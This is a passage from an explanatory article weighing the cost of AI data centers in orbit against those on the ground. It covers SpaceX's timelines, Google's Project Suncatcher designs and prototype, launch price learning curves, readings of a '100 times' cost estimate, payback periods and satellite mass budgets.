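| May 20 | SpaceX, in its share-sale filing | As early as 2028 | No date reported | Ehsan |
| June | SpaceX, presenting AI1 | Two prototypes in early 2027 | Afterwards | Tech Times |
| August 24 | Musk | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 2028 | Ehsan |
| September 10 | Bret Johnsen, finance chief | 2027 | From 2028 | Griessel |
| November 7 | Musk | Third quarter of 2027 | By 2029 | Liang |

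Ehsan describes the schedules in Musk's August post and the filing as at least a year apart, but the gap could be much smaller, because the filing's "as early as 2028" includes January, just after the quarter Musk named. SpaceX may also have meant commercial satellites in the filing and prototypes in June. The first launch dates are plausible for a company that builds its own rockets and satellites, but the dates for launching large numbers of satellites are much harder to believe.

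In the same filing, SpaceX warned investors that its orbital data centers involved "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies" and might never become commercially viable, TechRadar reported. The company also referred to "technologies that do not exist". It listed risks from launch and radiation and the difficulty of repairing or replacing equipment in orbit, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Backs Secondhand Page Claim as Google Tests Orbital AI* (2026).

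Companies selling shares list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that SpaceX's managers expect to fail. SpaceX is more confident with customers, telling them on its product page that the satellites use "proven technology". Starlink has proved the laser links and the mass production of satellites, but no one has yet proved that a satellite can cool and run a full rack of AI chips for years at a competitive cost.

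### Why SpaceX is still building on the ground

SpaceX's spending fits Corio's advice better than Musk's forecasts do. In September, Johnsen spoke of 5 to 10 GW of ground capacity by 2027. On October 20, Musk told investors the company could add about 10 GW in 2027 alone. By November 3 the estimate was about 13 GW, according to Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They compare the 13 GW to all the data center capacity Google has built since 1999, and have already identified more than 9 GW of SpaceX's total.

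SpaceX is also building quickly on the ground. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that one building in Memphis took about five months and that another, just over the state line in Mississippi, should take about four. SpaceX has used truck-mounted gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid, and is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries. At that speed, a company willing to make its own power would not gain the two-year head start that could justify paying three times as much for orbit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, already pays SpaceX a reported $1.25 billion a month for computing on the ground, more than Google does.

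Supporters can reply that ground sites serve today's demand and earn money until launch becomes cheap. Musk said the case for orbit would become compelling once the cost of reaching it "drops to a low number". JPMorgan's analysts expect the same sequence, forecasting that SpaceX will expand to about 9 GW on the ground by 2029 and then turn to orbit for further growth, Benzinga reported in August.

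This reply is reasonable, but it accepts Corio's order of events, with options on Earth first and options in space later. The remaining dispute is whether growth on Earth will stall around 2028. Musk's best evidence is that manufacturers have sold out of gas turbines through 2030, because only three companies cast the blades and vanes. But Parrack and Moorhouse took the turbine backlog into account and still didn't consider power a fundamental limit.

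In SemiAnalysis's main forecast, orbital data centers cost only about 30% more than those on Earth by the early 2030s, but Earth still has plenty of room, so operators would go to space by choice. In what it calls the "Elon Musk scenario", additions of data center capacity on the ground peak in 2028 and stay low for decades while chip production keeps growing, so operators have to build in orbit. If SpaceX adds 13 GW on the ground in 2027, the second scenario will look less likely, unless the construction provokes the local bans that supporters of orbital computing expect. SpaceX has already faced complaints about noise and is trying to buy hundreds of homes near its sites, partly in response.

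### Other backers, and the lack of a reply to Corio

Starcloud has the longest record of running a data center chip in orbit. SpaceX launched Starcloud's test satellite in November 2025 with an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in data centers on Earth, and Starcloud was running AI models on it within weeks. The test showed that such a chip can survive launch and work in space. It provides almost no evidence about the cost of a gigawatt of computing in orbit, because it did not involve large radiators, links between satellites or mass production.

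Blue Origin, the rocket company Jeff Bezos founded, has asked the FCC for permission to launch up to 51,600 data center satellites under the name Project Sunrise. Its interest suggests the idea isn't Musk's alone, but Blue Origin also sells launches and would profit from new demand for them. Nvidia has prepared a version of its Vera Rubin hardware for orbit, but it can sell chips whether data centers are built in space or on Earth.

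SpaceX, Musk and Starcloud do not appear to have responded publicly to Corio's estimate. When a newsletter analyst predicted that SpaceX would spend $470 billion over five quarters, Musk responded that people severely underestimated how efficiently SpaceX uses capital. He was referring to the company's overall spending and gave no cost per gigawatt in orbit.

On November 8, after reports of Corio's talk had spread, Musk endorsed a prediction attributed to Google's co-founder Larry Page. A podcast host had said he'd heard that Page answered "five nines", or 99.999%, when asked what share of computing would end up in space. EconoTimes found no statement from Page, and the story included neither a date nor a cost.

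## Google's own space project and its cost target

Google's published research implies a much slower move to space than Musk predicts. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, likening it to its earlier long-term bets on self-driving cars and quantum computing, and released the project's first research the same day. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) starts from a future in which most AI computing happens in orbit and works backward to the problems engineers would have to solve first. Its cost case depends on launch prices falling to $200 per kilogram by about 2035.

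### Why the satellites would fly so close together

A single large data center wouldn't fit on any rocket, so people or robots would have to assemble it in orbit. The Google researchers prefer a group of smaller satellites, which can launch whole and avoid debris more easily. The drawback is that chips on different satellites must exchange data by laser.

Inside Google's data centers, each chip has connections that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second in total. The researchers want about 10,000 gigabits per second.

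The researchers would use equipment that data centers already have, which sends many colors of infrared light at once. Twenty-four colors at 400 gigabits per second each make 9,600 gigabits per second. But a receiver for all 24 needs about 240 microwatts of light, and a 5-watt laser sent through a 10 cm telescope delivers at most 1.6 microwatts over 5,000 km, because the beam spreads to a radius of at least 95 meters. The received power quadruples each time the distance halves. The researchers calculate that all 24 colors would work at up to about 300 km.

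The satellites would fly much closer than that because a short link leaves room for more beams. Four beams fit through the same 10 cm opening at 1.25 km, and sixteen fit at 320 meters. Sixteen beams could carry about 150,000 gigabits per second. In a laboratory test with both ends stationary, the researchers sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a short gap, well below the target for even one beam.

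Their example is a flat cluster of 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 km. Every satellite stays within 1 km of the center, and neighbors are roughly 100 to 200 meters apart. The satellites follow slightly different orbits but all take the same time to circle the Earth, so the group stays together with very little use of engines. The cluster stretches and returns to its original shape twice per orbit. The Earth's bulge would slowly pull the satellites out of formation, but the researchers found that a small change to the cluster's proportions removes most of the drift.

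One cluster would still be small by AI industry standards. If each satellite had 28 kW of solar power, the researchers' estimate for a recent Starlink satellite, the cluster would generate about 2.3 MW. Google would need roughly 440 clusters to match a 1 GW campus.

### How launch could fall to $200 per kilogram

The main forecast uses a learning curve, the tendency of a product's price to fall by a steady percentage each time total output doubles. SpaceX's lowest price fell from at least $30,000 per kilogram on its first rocket, Falcon 1, to about $1,800 on the much larger Falcon Heavy. By then the company had launched a total of about 400 tons. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that the price fell about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled.

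They then extend the curve from that point. After *n* more doublings the price is $1,800 × 0.8ⁿ, which reaches $200 after just under ten. Ten doublings multiply the mass by about a thousand, so SpaceX would have to launch roughly 370,000 more tons. At 200 tons per Starship, that is about 1,800 launches, or 180 a year for ten years. At 100 tons each, the payload implied by Musk's arithmetic, it would take about 370 a year. Neither rate is absurd, since Morgan Stanley assumes 341 launches in 2030.

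The result is very sensitive to the learning rate. The researchers found rates of 18 to 24% using other reasonable choices of data. From the same starting point, a rate of 24% would require about 100,000 tons and a rate of 18% about 860,000. The researchers warn that the starting point matters a great deal. They calculate that the price would still fall to about $300 if SpaceX launched 72% less mass than planned.

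Launch prices haven't followed the learning curve since Falcon Heavy's debut. SpaceX has launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, which would weigh 2,600 tons even if all of them were the lighter early model. At a 20% learning rate, that much mass should have brought the price down to $1,000 per kilogram or less. The researchers' figure for a reusable Falcon 9, which launches Starlink, is $3,600. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that SpaceX's launch costs have fallen to about $1,000. If that is what SpaceX itself spends, it hasn't passed most of the savings on to its customers.

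The researchers' second method deals with this gap by estimating what a Starship launch would cost SpaceX and then adding a profit margin. With no reuse, they get about $460 per kilogram. The cost falls to about $60 if every component flies ten times and about $15 if every component flies a hundred times. Fuel alone costs about $8. At a 75% margin, the highest estimate they found for SpaceX, a cost of $60 would mean a price of about $240.

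A price of $200 is therefore possible with fairly modest reuse, but Starship has to achieve that reuse first. Morgan Stanley's reuse forecasts would put ten flights per upper stage in the early or mid-2030s, which fits the Google team's date.

Demand is a harder problem. The researchers think launches are unlikely to grow this fast without large new constellations from companies other than SpaceX, and they suggest orbital computing as a possibility. But orbital computing depends on the low launch price that this growth is supposed to bring. If all 370,000 tons were satellites with Starlink's ratio of mass to power, customers would have to launch about 18 GW of them at above-target prices before the price fell to the target. SpaceX could get around this by launching its own satellites at cost or by accepting losses for several years.

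### What $200 per kilogram would mean per kilowatt

To compare the cost of launch with the cost of electricity, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues multiply the launch price per kilogram by a satellite's mass, then divide by its power and its years of service. A recent Starlink satellite weighs 575 kg, and they estimate its power from the apparent size of its solar panels. At $200 per kilogram, the satellite costs $115,000 to launch, or about $4,100 per kilowatt. Over five years of service, that is roughly $810 per kilowatt per year.

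| Satellite | Mass (kg) | Power (kW) | Mass per kilowatt (kg) | Life (years) | Launch cost per kilowatt a year, at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink v2 mini | 575 | 28 | 21 | 5 | $810 |
| Starlink v1 | 260 | 7 | 37 | 5 | $1,470 |
| Iridium | 860 | 2 | 430 | 12.5 | $6,900 |
| OneWeb | 150 | 0.8 | 188 | 5 | $7,500 |

OneWeb's satellite is the lightest of the four but has the highest launch cost per kilowatt per year, because it produces so little power. Iridium's satellite has more than twice as much mass per kilowatt as OneWeb's, but its launch cost is spread over a much longer life. Both are communications satellites that never needed much power, so Starlink is a better guide to what a company could build for computing.

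A Starlink satellite is an imperfect guide to a computing satellite. In an ordinary orbit, it spends part of each circuit in shadow, so it never has to shed 28 kW of heat continuously. A computing satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would have to, and would need radiators for it, although it could leave out Starlink's large antennas.

The researchers estimate that American data centers spend $570 to $3,000 a year on power for each kilowatt of computing equipment. The low figure is based on electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and little overhead for cooling, and the high one on electricity at 25 cents, far above ordinary industrial prices. The $810 for Starlink is therefore close to what a large data center would pay, while OneWeb's $7,500 is many times higher.

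Operators also have to pay for launch in advance. If capital costs 10% a year, the Starlink launch, spread over five years, costs nearly $1,100 a year instead of $810. For a company with cheap power, this makes orbit somewhat more expensive instead of roughly equal in cost.

The more serious limitation is that the calculation leaves out the spacecraft, the building on the ground and the chips. The researchers say it is not "a full economic analysis".

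If launch and electricity did cost the same, they would cancel out, and the cost multiple would depend on how the cost of a spacecraft compares with that of the building and equipment it replaces. Google's researchers don't say which costs more. They conclude that the core ideas "are not precluded by fundamental physics or insurmountable economic barriers", as quoted in Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025). That conclusion is a reason to keep studying the idea, but it doesn't predict that computing in space will be cheap.

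### The satellite Google launched in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, Beals (2026) announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* that Google's first test satellite had launched on Transporter-18, a SpaceX flight shared by many customers. The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator, and Google developed it with Planet, a company that builds and operates imaging satellites.

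The satellite's 1 kW supply limits it to running one of its four TPUs at a time, for about 20 minutes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*. Other reports give 15 minutes and attribute the limit to heat. Haslam (2026) gave this explanation before the launch in *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs*, and NPR gave it on launch day in *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). Power could limit how many chips run at once, while heat limits how long each one runs. A Google employee wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy, which suggests the satellite draws on a battery during a session.

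After about three weeks of checks, engineers sent the satellite a request as it passed over a ground station. The satellite ran Gemma 4, one of Google's openly available AI models, and returned a haiku while flying over Svalbard in the Norwegian Arctic. Google described this as the first AI response from a data center TPU in orbit (Beals, 2026, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). Starcloud had already done much the same with an Nvidia chip.

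The test shows that a TPU can survive a launch and run a model in orbit. Over the planned year, Google should also learn how well the cooling works and how often radiation causes errors, which it has so far studied with a proton beam on the ground. Those results will affect the cost of later designs, because they help determine how long a satellite lasts and how much it must weigh. Beals told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the satellite and that the team is looking for more efficient ways to cool the chips.

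But the mission, which Beals called "a very minimal test", can't show what a kilowatt of computing in orbit would cost. One test satellite carries all of its own design and testing costs, whereas the cost of a large constellation would depend on mass production. Google's chip also sits idle most of the time. Even if it ran for 20 minutes on every orbit, it would work for only about a fifth of the day, while a commercial operator would need to keep all of its chips running almost continuously.

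The October test is also smaller than the one Google first described. In November 2025, Planet said it would deploy two prototypes by early 2027, flying in tandem with a fast link between them, but the October satellite flies alone. If the chips keep working, Google now plans to launch a linked pair with more power in 2027. Until then, nobody will have tested the close laser links that the 81-satellite design depends on.

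### Whether Google contradicts itself

Google's energy chief says computing in orbit could cost up to 100 times as much as on Earth, while the company's researchers think launch could become affordable. The simplest explanation is that they mean different years. Corio seems to have been describing the present, since the Chinese account of her talk says she also called the technology nowhere near ready, while the researchers were writing about the mid-2030s.

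Beals's timetable fits both of them. He told NPR on launch day that he didn't expect computing in space to be cheaper "in the next five years" and thought it would take longer. On that timetable, space wouldn't reach cost parity before October 2031. But he didn't say how many times more expensive orbit would be, so his view is as consistent with twice the cost as with 100 times.

The two positions would conflict if Corio had meant her figure to apply in 2035 too. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like Starlink's would cost about $4 billion per gigawatt, or a quarter of the roughly $17 billion that infrastructure on the ground costs in the earlier illustration. Even launching a satellite as heavy for its power as Iridium's would cost only about five times as much as building the infrastructure on the ground. The Chinese version of Corio's remark, in which launch alone costs up to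 100 times as much as construction on Earth, can't be true of the future that Google's researchers expect.

If a data center in space costs 100 times more than one on Earth today, the two could still cost nearly the same in the long run, but not through cheaper launch alone. A fall in the launch price from $3,600 to $200 would cut launch costs by a factor of 18. Even if launch were the entire cost of an orbital data center, it would still cost between 5 and 6 times more than one on Earth. The rest of the reduction would have to come from better satellites. Large improvements are possible, since Starlink's newer model needs about a ninth of OneWeb's mass for each kilowatt. A very high estimate for a heavy satellite now is therefore compatible with a much lower one for a light, mass-produced satellite later.

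Google's spending is also consistent with Corio's advice. Beals described his team as small. In May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said he expected capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion that year as Google builds computing infrastructure and develops chips. A company with that budget can pay for a few test satellites without expecting orbit to be a good place for its next data center.

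Google disagrees more sharply with Musk. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk said space would be the cheapest place for AI within two years, "three at the latest", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Beals's answer puts that date no earlier than October 2031, more than two and a half years after Musk's outer limit. Beals doesn't rule out most computing eventually happening in space, but he expects Earth and orbit to suit different uses for a long time.

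### Google's financial ties to SpaceX

Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed a 6.11% stake in SpaceX at the end of 2025, according to TechRadar, citing Bloomberg. At SpaceX's market value of roughly $1.8 trillion in early November 2026, a stake of that size would be worth about $110 billion. Alphabet's share is probably smaller now, because SpaceX has since bought xAI and sold stock to the public, but the investment is likely still very large. Part of SpaceX's value depends on investors believing in orbital data centers, so Corio's estimate ran against one of her employer's financial interests.

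Google is also a customer of SpaceX, which launched the October satellite. TechRadar says the two companies have reportedly discussed launches for later Suncatcher hardware. The Google researchers based their whole cost analysis on SpaceX's prices because SpaceX is by far the leading launch company.

Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for computing capacity on the ground, the kind Corio recommends, although SpaceX is the company that most wants to move computing to space. Jezebel's *Google Throwing an Extra Billion Dollars a Month at SpaceX* (2026) relays an MSN report that the figure comes from one of SpaceX's securities filings.

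Google also has reasons to discourage data centers in space. SpaceX now competes with Google in AI through xAI, and Google has invested far more in data centers on Earth than in satellites. Because Google has interests on both sides, its finances are a poor guide to whether her estimate is too high or too low.

The ratio of space to Earth costs could be higher for Google than for SpaceX. In the Google researchers' example, which assumes tenfold reuse of Starship, a launch costs SpaceX $60 per kilogram, while a customer pays about $240. For a satellite like Starlink's, SpaceX would spend about $250 a year per kilowatt on launch and Google nearly $1,000. Alphabet's stake in SpaceX would offset some of the difference by returning about 6 cents of every dollar of SpaceX's profit at the 2025 percentage. The researchers expect competition from companies such as Blue Origin to reduce SpaceX's margins,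 but until then, orbital computing could become affordable for SpaceX years before it does for Google.

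## What the figure measures, and how investors and industry read it

Converting Corio's multiple into dollars requires choosing which cost on Earth to multiply by 100. She may have meant the buildings and power equipment, the whole data center including its chips, or the energy bill her own team manages. The table shows a dollar figure for each, reconstructed from published costs on the ground. None of these figures comes from Corio.

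| What the multiple applies to | Cost on Earth per kW | 100 times that, per kW | 100 times that, per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure cost | $10,000 to $40,000 | $1 million to $4 million | $1 trillion to $4 trillion |
| Full cost | $50,000 | $5 million | $5 trillion |
| Energy, per year | $570 to $3,000 | $57,000 to $300,000 | $57 billion to $300 billion |

If "100 times" applies only to energy costs, it comes to between $285 billion and $1.5 trillion per gigawatt over five years. The estimate could therefore mean anything from $285 billion to $5 trillion.

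Corio's remark, as reported, fits the two larger readings better. The Information's version suggests full cost, and the Chinese one is closer to infrastructure cost. No version mentions energy bills. But energy is Corio's field, and Google researchers have compared launch costs with the cost of powering a data center, so she could have heard such a ratio at work.

### What a kilowatt costs on the ground

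The infrastructure range comes from *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study by a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The range is a benchmark for the United States, and Turyshev warns that other countries need their own figures.

Van Berkel's itemized estimate in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) is near the top of that range. For a 1 GW site, van Berkel lists $14 billion to $18 billion for electrical equipment, $5 billion to $10 billion for cooling, $7 billion to $12 billion for land and construction, and up to $1 billion for water and utilities. The total is roughly $26,000 to $41,000 per kilowatt.

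Other evidence points to the bottom of the range or below it. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, SpaceX built computing clusters at its Colossus II site for $2.7 million per megawatt ($2,700 per kilowatt), about a quarter of the industry benchmark. This implies a benchmark of about $11,000 per kilowatt. If Corio's multiple applied to SpaceX's cost, a kilowatt in orbit would cost $270,000, far less than the $4 million at the top of Turyshev's range.

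Estimates of full cost agree more closely. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, use $50 billion per gigawatt, and van Berkel gives $35 billion to $60 billion. SpaceX (2026) reported on its August 4 earnings call that it spent $15.8 billion on AI computing in the second quarter, while its capacity grew from 1 GW to 1.4 GW. That is about $40 billion per gigawatt added, but it is only a rough check because the company pays for much of its equipment before switching it on.

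Cape Fear Advisors (2026) gives a lower figure in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter. It calculates that SpaceX would have to spend at least $225 billion in 2027 to reach its target of 13 GW by the end of that year. If SpaceX starts the year with 2 GW, that is about $20 billion for each gigawatt added. But the $225 billion is a minimum for 2027 alone, and some of the cost could fall in 2026 or 2028.

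Van Berkel's figure for energy, $0.6 billion a year for a gigawatt, equals $600 per kilowatt, almost the same as the Google researchers' low figure of $570. R&D World reported that Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Musk, put energy at 10 to 15% of a data center's total cost of ownership. At a full cost of $50,000 per kilowatt and five years of service, that share would be about $1,100 to $1,800 a year, well below the $3,000 figure.

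If only the energy bill is multiplied by 100, the total cost rises by much less than 100 times. With energy at $600 a year, a kilowatt on the ground costs $53,000 over five years, including the data center itself. If everything except energy cost the same in orbit, the total there would be $350,000, less than 7 times as much. With energy at $3,000 a year, the total in orbit would be about 24 times the total on the ground.

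### How the chips dilute the multiple

In the earlier illustration, chips cost twice as much as infrastructure on Earth, which could mean $30,000 per kilowatt for chips and $15,000 for infrastructure. If chip costs stayed the same, infrastructure at 10 times the price would make the whole data center 4 times as expensive, and infrastructure at 100 times the price would make it 34 times as expensive.

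Published estimates of these proportions differ. Van Berkel attributes 35 to 40% of a site's construction cost to computing hardware, nearly the reverse of the example. Under the benchmark implied by Morningstar's figures, hardware would account for almost four fifths of a $50,000 total.

| Assumed costs on Earth | Hardware's share | Full-cost multiple if infrastructure costs 10 times as much | Full-cost multiple if infrastructure costs 100 times as much |
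|---|---|---|---|
| $11,000 infrastructure (Morningstar), $50,000 in total | 78% | 3 | 23 |
| $15,000 infrastructure, $30,000 chips | 67% | 4 | 34 |
| Upper end of van Berkel's hardware share | 40% | 6.4 | 60 |

If Corio was talking about infrastructure alone, a whole data center in space would cost at most 23 to 60 times as much as one on Earth, depending on the share of the total cost assigned to infrastructure, and even the low end would be ruinous. That share matters more if infrastructure costs 10 times as much, because the multiple for the whole data center then ranges from 3 to more than 6, and current rents could cover the low end of that range but not the high end.

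Musk said on the August call that SpaceX expects to use his cheaper version of Nvidia's rack on the ground as well as in orbit, so it wouldn't narrow the gap. If the price of hardware fell from $30,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt in both places, the orbital data center with infrastructure at 10 times the price on Earth would cost $170,000 per kilowatt instead of $180,000, and the one on the ground would cost $35,000 instead of $45,000. The gap would still be $135,000, and the multiple would rise from 4 to nearly 5.

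### Jim Chanos's $5 trillion

Jim Chanos, a short seller best known for betting against Enron before it collapsed, took Corio's remark to refer to the full cost. TechRadar reported that he read it as $5 trillion per gigawatt, 100 times the SemiAnalysis figure. He wrote on X that the gap between her view and the estimates of SpaceX's management and bulls "should give pause to anyone trying to model this business out."

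A short seller borrows shares, sells them and profits if he buys them back for less. If Chanos has bet against SpaceX, he gains when investors take Corio's highest number seriously. He was critical of the company well before she spoke. In a debate on June 21, he argued that radiation protection and cooling would be the largest costs of computing in space and that data center equipment often breaks, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

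Chanos's figure of $5 trillion per gigawatt follows from one reading of the maximum, but he left out the "up to". It also can't be a forecast of what anyone would spend, because a single gigawatt would cost nearly three times SpaceX's market value, and the 100 GW a year that Musk has described would cost $500 trillion, roughly four times the world's annual economic output. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that analysts expect SpaceX's capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028. The whole 2028 budget would buy about 40 MW in orbit at Chanos's price, compared with almost 4 GW on the ground.

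His point about the gap is stronger than his dollar figure. Published estimates of the cost multiple range from 1.3 (SemiAnalysis's forecast for the early 2030s) to 100. Some of that gap probably exists because the estimates are for different years. But an investor valuing SpaceX today has to choose a multiple and the year it applies, and a modest change in either can turn a large profit into a loss.

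### SpaceX's payback claim and TIKR's century

The investment research site TIKR used the cost multiple to estimate how long data centers in orbit would take to pay for themselves. It started from SpaceX finance chief Bret Johnsen's claim that the company's new capacity pays for itself in under a year. If the same capacity costs 100 times as much in orbit and rents for the same price, the payback period grows to as long as a century, TechRadar reported. At 10 times the cost, it is about a decade.

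Johnsen told investors in August that current prices meant "a less than one year payback on our new capital deployments for compute." He compared the spending to an ordinary cost of producing goods. Data center owners who rent out space usually wait 10 to 15 years for a stable return. Bavto (2026), writing on the data center site Baxtel, objected that SpaceX never said which costs it was counting. They could include the power equipment, cooling plant, land and financing, or only the chips.

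Whether the cost of a data center includes its chips makes a large difference. Morningstar divided SpaceX's disclosed building cost by its monthly income from Anthropic and got a payback of about a month. That cost can't include the chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, so a one-month payback would mean that each chip, with its share of the building, cost less than $4,000. Advanced AI chips cost several times that.

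The contracts are a better test of Johnsen's claim. By the earlier estimate, Google's contract is worth $50 billion to $67 billion per gigawatt a year. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion, SpaceX earns that back in 9 to 12 months, so the claim is believable for a contract like Google's. Anthropic pays less than half as much per chip, so with the same power per chip, its contract would take 1.6 to 2.2 years to cover the cost. Bavto's lower count for Anthropic, a little over 220,000 chips, would shorten the payback to between 1.1 and 1.5 years.

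Payback takes longer still for SpaceX's AI segment as a whole. The segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, Gerut reported, and its capacity reached 1.7 GW by the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Based on average capacity over the quarter, that is about $20 billion per gigawatt a year and a payback of 2.6 years. This is only a rough measure of rents, because the segment includes advertising and subscriptions, SpaceX uses some of the chips for its own Grok models, and Google's payments began only in October.

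TIKR's calculation is more useful when it includes how long the equipment lasts. The break-even limit given earlier, 5 times the cost on Earth, is five years of service divided by a one-year payback period, assuming rents stay level. The table applies the same formula to the other estimates.

| Basis for the payback period | Payback on Earth | Highest multiple that recovers its cost in five years |
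|---|---|---|
| Google's contract | 9 to 12 months | 5 to 6.7 |
| Anthropic's contract, 325,000 chips | 1.6 to 2.2 years | 2.3 to 3.1 |
| SpaceX's whole AI segment, third quarter | 2.6 years | 1.9 |
| Chanos's estimate for chip rental companies | 5.6 to 6.7 years | 0.75 to 0.9 |

Chanos's row is based on his June remarks that companies renting out AI chips earn a pretax return of only 5 to 8% a year, assuming the chips last 10 years. Such a company would collect 15 to 18% of its investment each year, including 10% to replace worn-out equipment. If that is right, a satellite that works for five years can't recover its cost even if it costs no more than a data center on Earth. Chanos's conclusion that orbital computing is a bad investment therefore doesn't depend on Corio's number. However, his return and Johnsen's payback can't both describe the same business, and SpaceX's contract with Google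 is good evidence that some new capacity earns far more than Chanos allowed.

Running costs and falling rents would lower all these limits. Each 10% of revenue that an orbital operator spends on running the satellites lowers the limit of 5 by 0.5. If rents fall by 20% a year, five years of income total only 3.4 times the first year's. Interest at 10% a year reduces that to about 2.7, before any running costs.

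Rents won't necessarily fall. In the June debate, the technology investor Val Zlatev answered Chanos that rents were rising even for chips six to eight years old, and that spot prices for computing had risen 40 to 50% since January. But today's rents are a weak guide to what SpaceX's satellites will earn, because SpaceX won't launch them in large numbers until 2028 at the earliest. Anthropic's contract ends in May 2029 and Google's in June 2029, so most of the satellites' income would depend on prices nobody has agreed yet.

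TIKR also assumed that Corio's multiple covers the chips. If it covers only infrastructure, a multiple of 10 gives a payback of 3 to 6.4 years instead of a decade, and an orbital data center might barely pay for itself. At a multiple of 100, payback would still take 23 to 60 years. A multiple of 100 comes close to being financially viable only if it applies to energy, with a payback of about 7 years where power on Earth is cheap.

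### Altman, Nvidia and other views from the industry

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed orbital data centers before Corio did, calling the idea "ridiculous" under current conditions earlier in 2026, TechRadar reported. His qualification leaves room for the idea to make sense later, much as Google's researchers expect. Altman gave no cost multiple, so his remark supports Corio's general view but not her figure. OpenAI competes with SpaceX's AI business and has committed to very large sites on the ground.

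Nvidia, by contrast, is marketing an orbital version of Vera Rubin, the Space-1 module, which suggests that it expects at least some customers. But others will pay for the spacecraft, the launch and any losses. A company can also profit from a small market for computing in space, such as processing satellite images before sending them down, even if data centers in orbit never compete with those on Earth.

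Some investors think the difficulties on Earth outweigh those in space. In a favorable June article based on the views of an investment chief named Visser, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) promised "free cooling, uninterrupted solar power, and no zoning fights." Cooling in orbit has no monthly bill, but the operator still has to buy and launch the radiators. Even if the radiators cost nothing, the saving would be small next to Corio's multiple, since van Berkel puts cooling at 15 to 20% of the cost of building a data center on the ground.

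## What launch and spacecraft would have to cost

On the ground, the infrastructure for one kilowatt of computing costs $10,000 to $40,000. To find the equivalent cost in orbit, Turyshev multiplies a satellite's mass by what each kilogram costs to build and launch, then adds the cost of communicating with the ground and running the satellite:

orbital cost per kW = (*L* + *B*) × *m* + links + operations

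*L* is the launch price per kilogram, *B* is the cost of building and testing a kilogram of spacecraft, and *m* is the number of kilograms launched per kilowatt of IT power. The formula leaves out the chips, which an operator has to buy whether the data center is on Earth or in space. Because *m* multiplies both *L* and *B*, doubling a satellite's mass for the same power doubles the cost of building and launching it.

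### Where the mass comes from

Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, based on a satellite with 1 MW of IT power in a dawn-dusk orbit. One megawatt is about eight times the power of the International Space Station. Turyshev chose this size to make the physics easy to follow and expects real operators to use groups of smaller satellites.

The solar panels account for 16.9 kg. For every kilowatt that reaches the chips, the satellite needs 1.25 kW in total, because pumps, steering, communications and other equipment use power too. Panels that produce 100 watts per kilogram would weigh 12.5 kg. Electrical losses raise this to 13.6 kg, and an allowance for time out of full sunlight raises it to 14.4 kg. The panels also lose 15% of their output over the satellite's life, and making them larger at launch to compensate brings the total to 16.9 kg.

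The radiators add 12.5 kg per kilowatt of computing. At 77°C, each square meter of radiator emits about 650 watts but absorbs 150 watts from its surroundings, leaving 500 watts of cooling. A kilowatt of computing, with its overhead, therefore needs 2.5 square meters, and each square meter has a mass of 5 kg.

Turyshev assumes the satellite never enters the Earth's shadow, so the estimate includes no battery mass. By the same method, batteries to cover the seasonal shadows at 600 km would add roughly 3 kg per kilowatt.

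Everything else adds 5 to 30 kg. This includes the frame, engines, propellant, shielding, communications equipment, and the packaging and cooling plates around the chips. This part of the estimate is the least certain because it depends on design choices rather than physics. Turyshev's more realistic example system, with twenty 100 kW satellites and four that relay data to the ground, comes to about 49 kg per kilowatt.

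These figures are higher than the 21 kg per kilowatt that Google's researchers estimated for a recent Starlink satellite, partly because they are calculated differently. The Starlink figure is mass divided by the output of new solar panels, whereas Turyshev divides mass by the power that still reaches the chips at the end of the satellite's life. His satellite starts with about 1.7 kW of panels for each kilowatt of computing. At that ratio, Starlink would weigh about 35 kg per kilowatt of computing, near the bottom of his range.

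SpaceX's claim of 70 kW per ton, or about 14 kg per kilowatt, is much harder to reconcile with this estimate. The best panels in the survey Turyshev used produce 165 watts per kilogram, which would reduce their share to about 10 kg. The lightest radiators anyone has proposed for this purpose would add 3.5 kg, leaving less than 1 kg for the rest of the spacecraft. SpaceX may be measuring power differently or expecting better panels, but it hasn't published a breakdown.

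### Why cooling adds mass but doesn't rule out the idea

Radiators work in a vacuum, and larger ones remove more heat. Turyshev's 1 MW satellite needs radiators that weigh 12.5 tons and have an area of 2,500 square meters, about a third of a soccer field. Folding them into a rocket and deploying them is difficult but physically possible.

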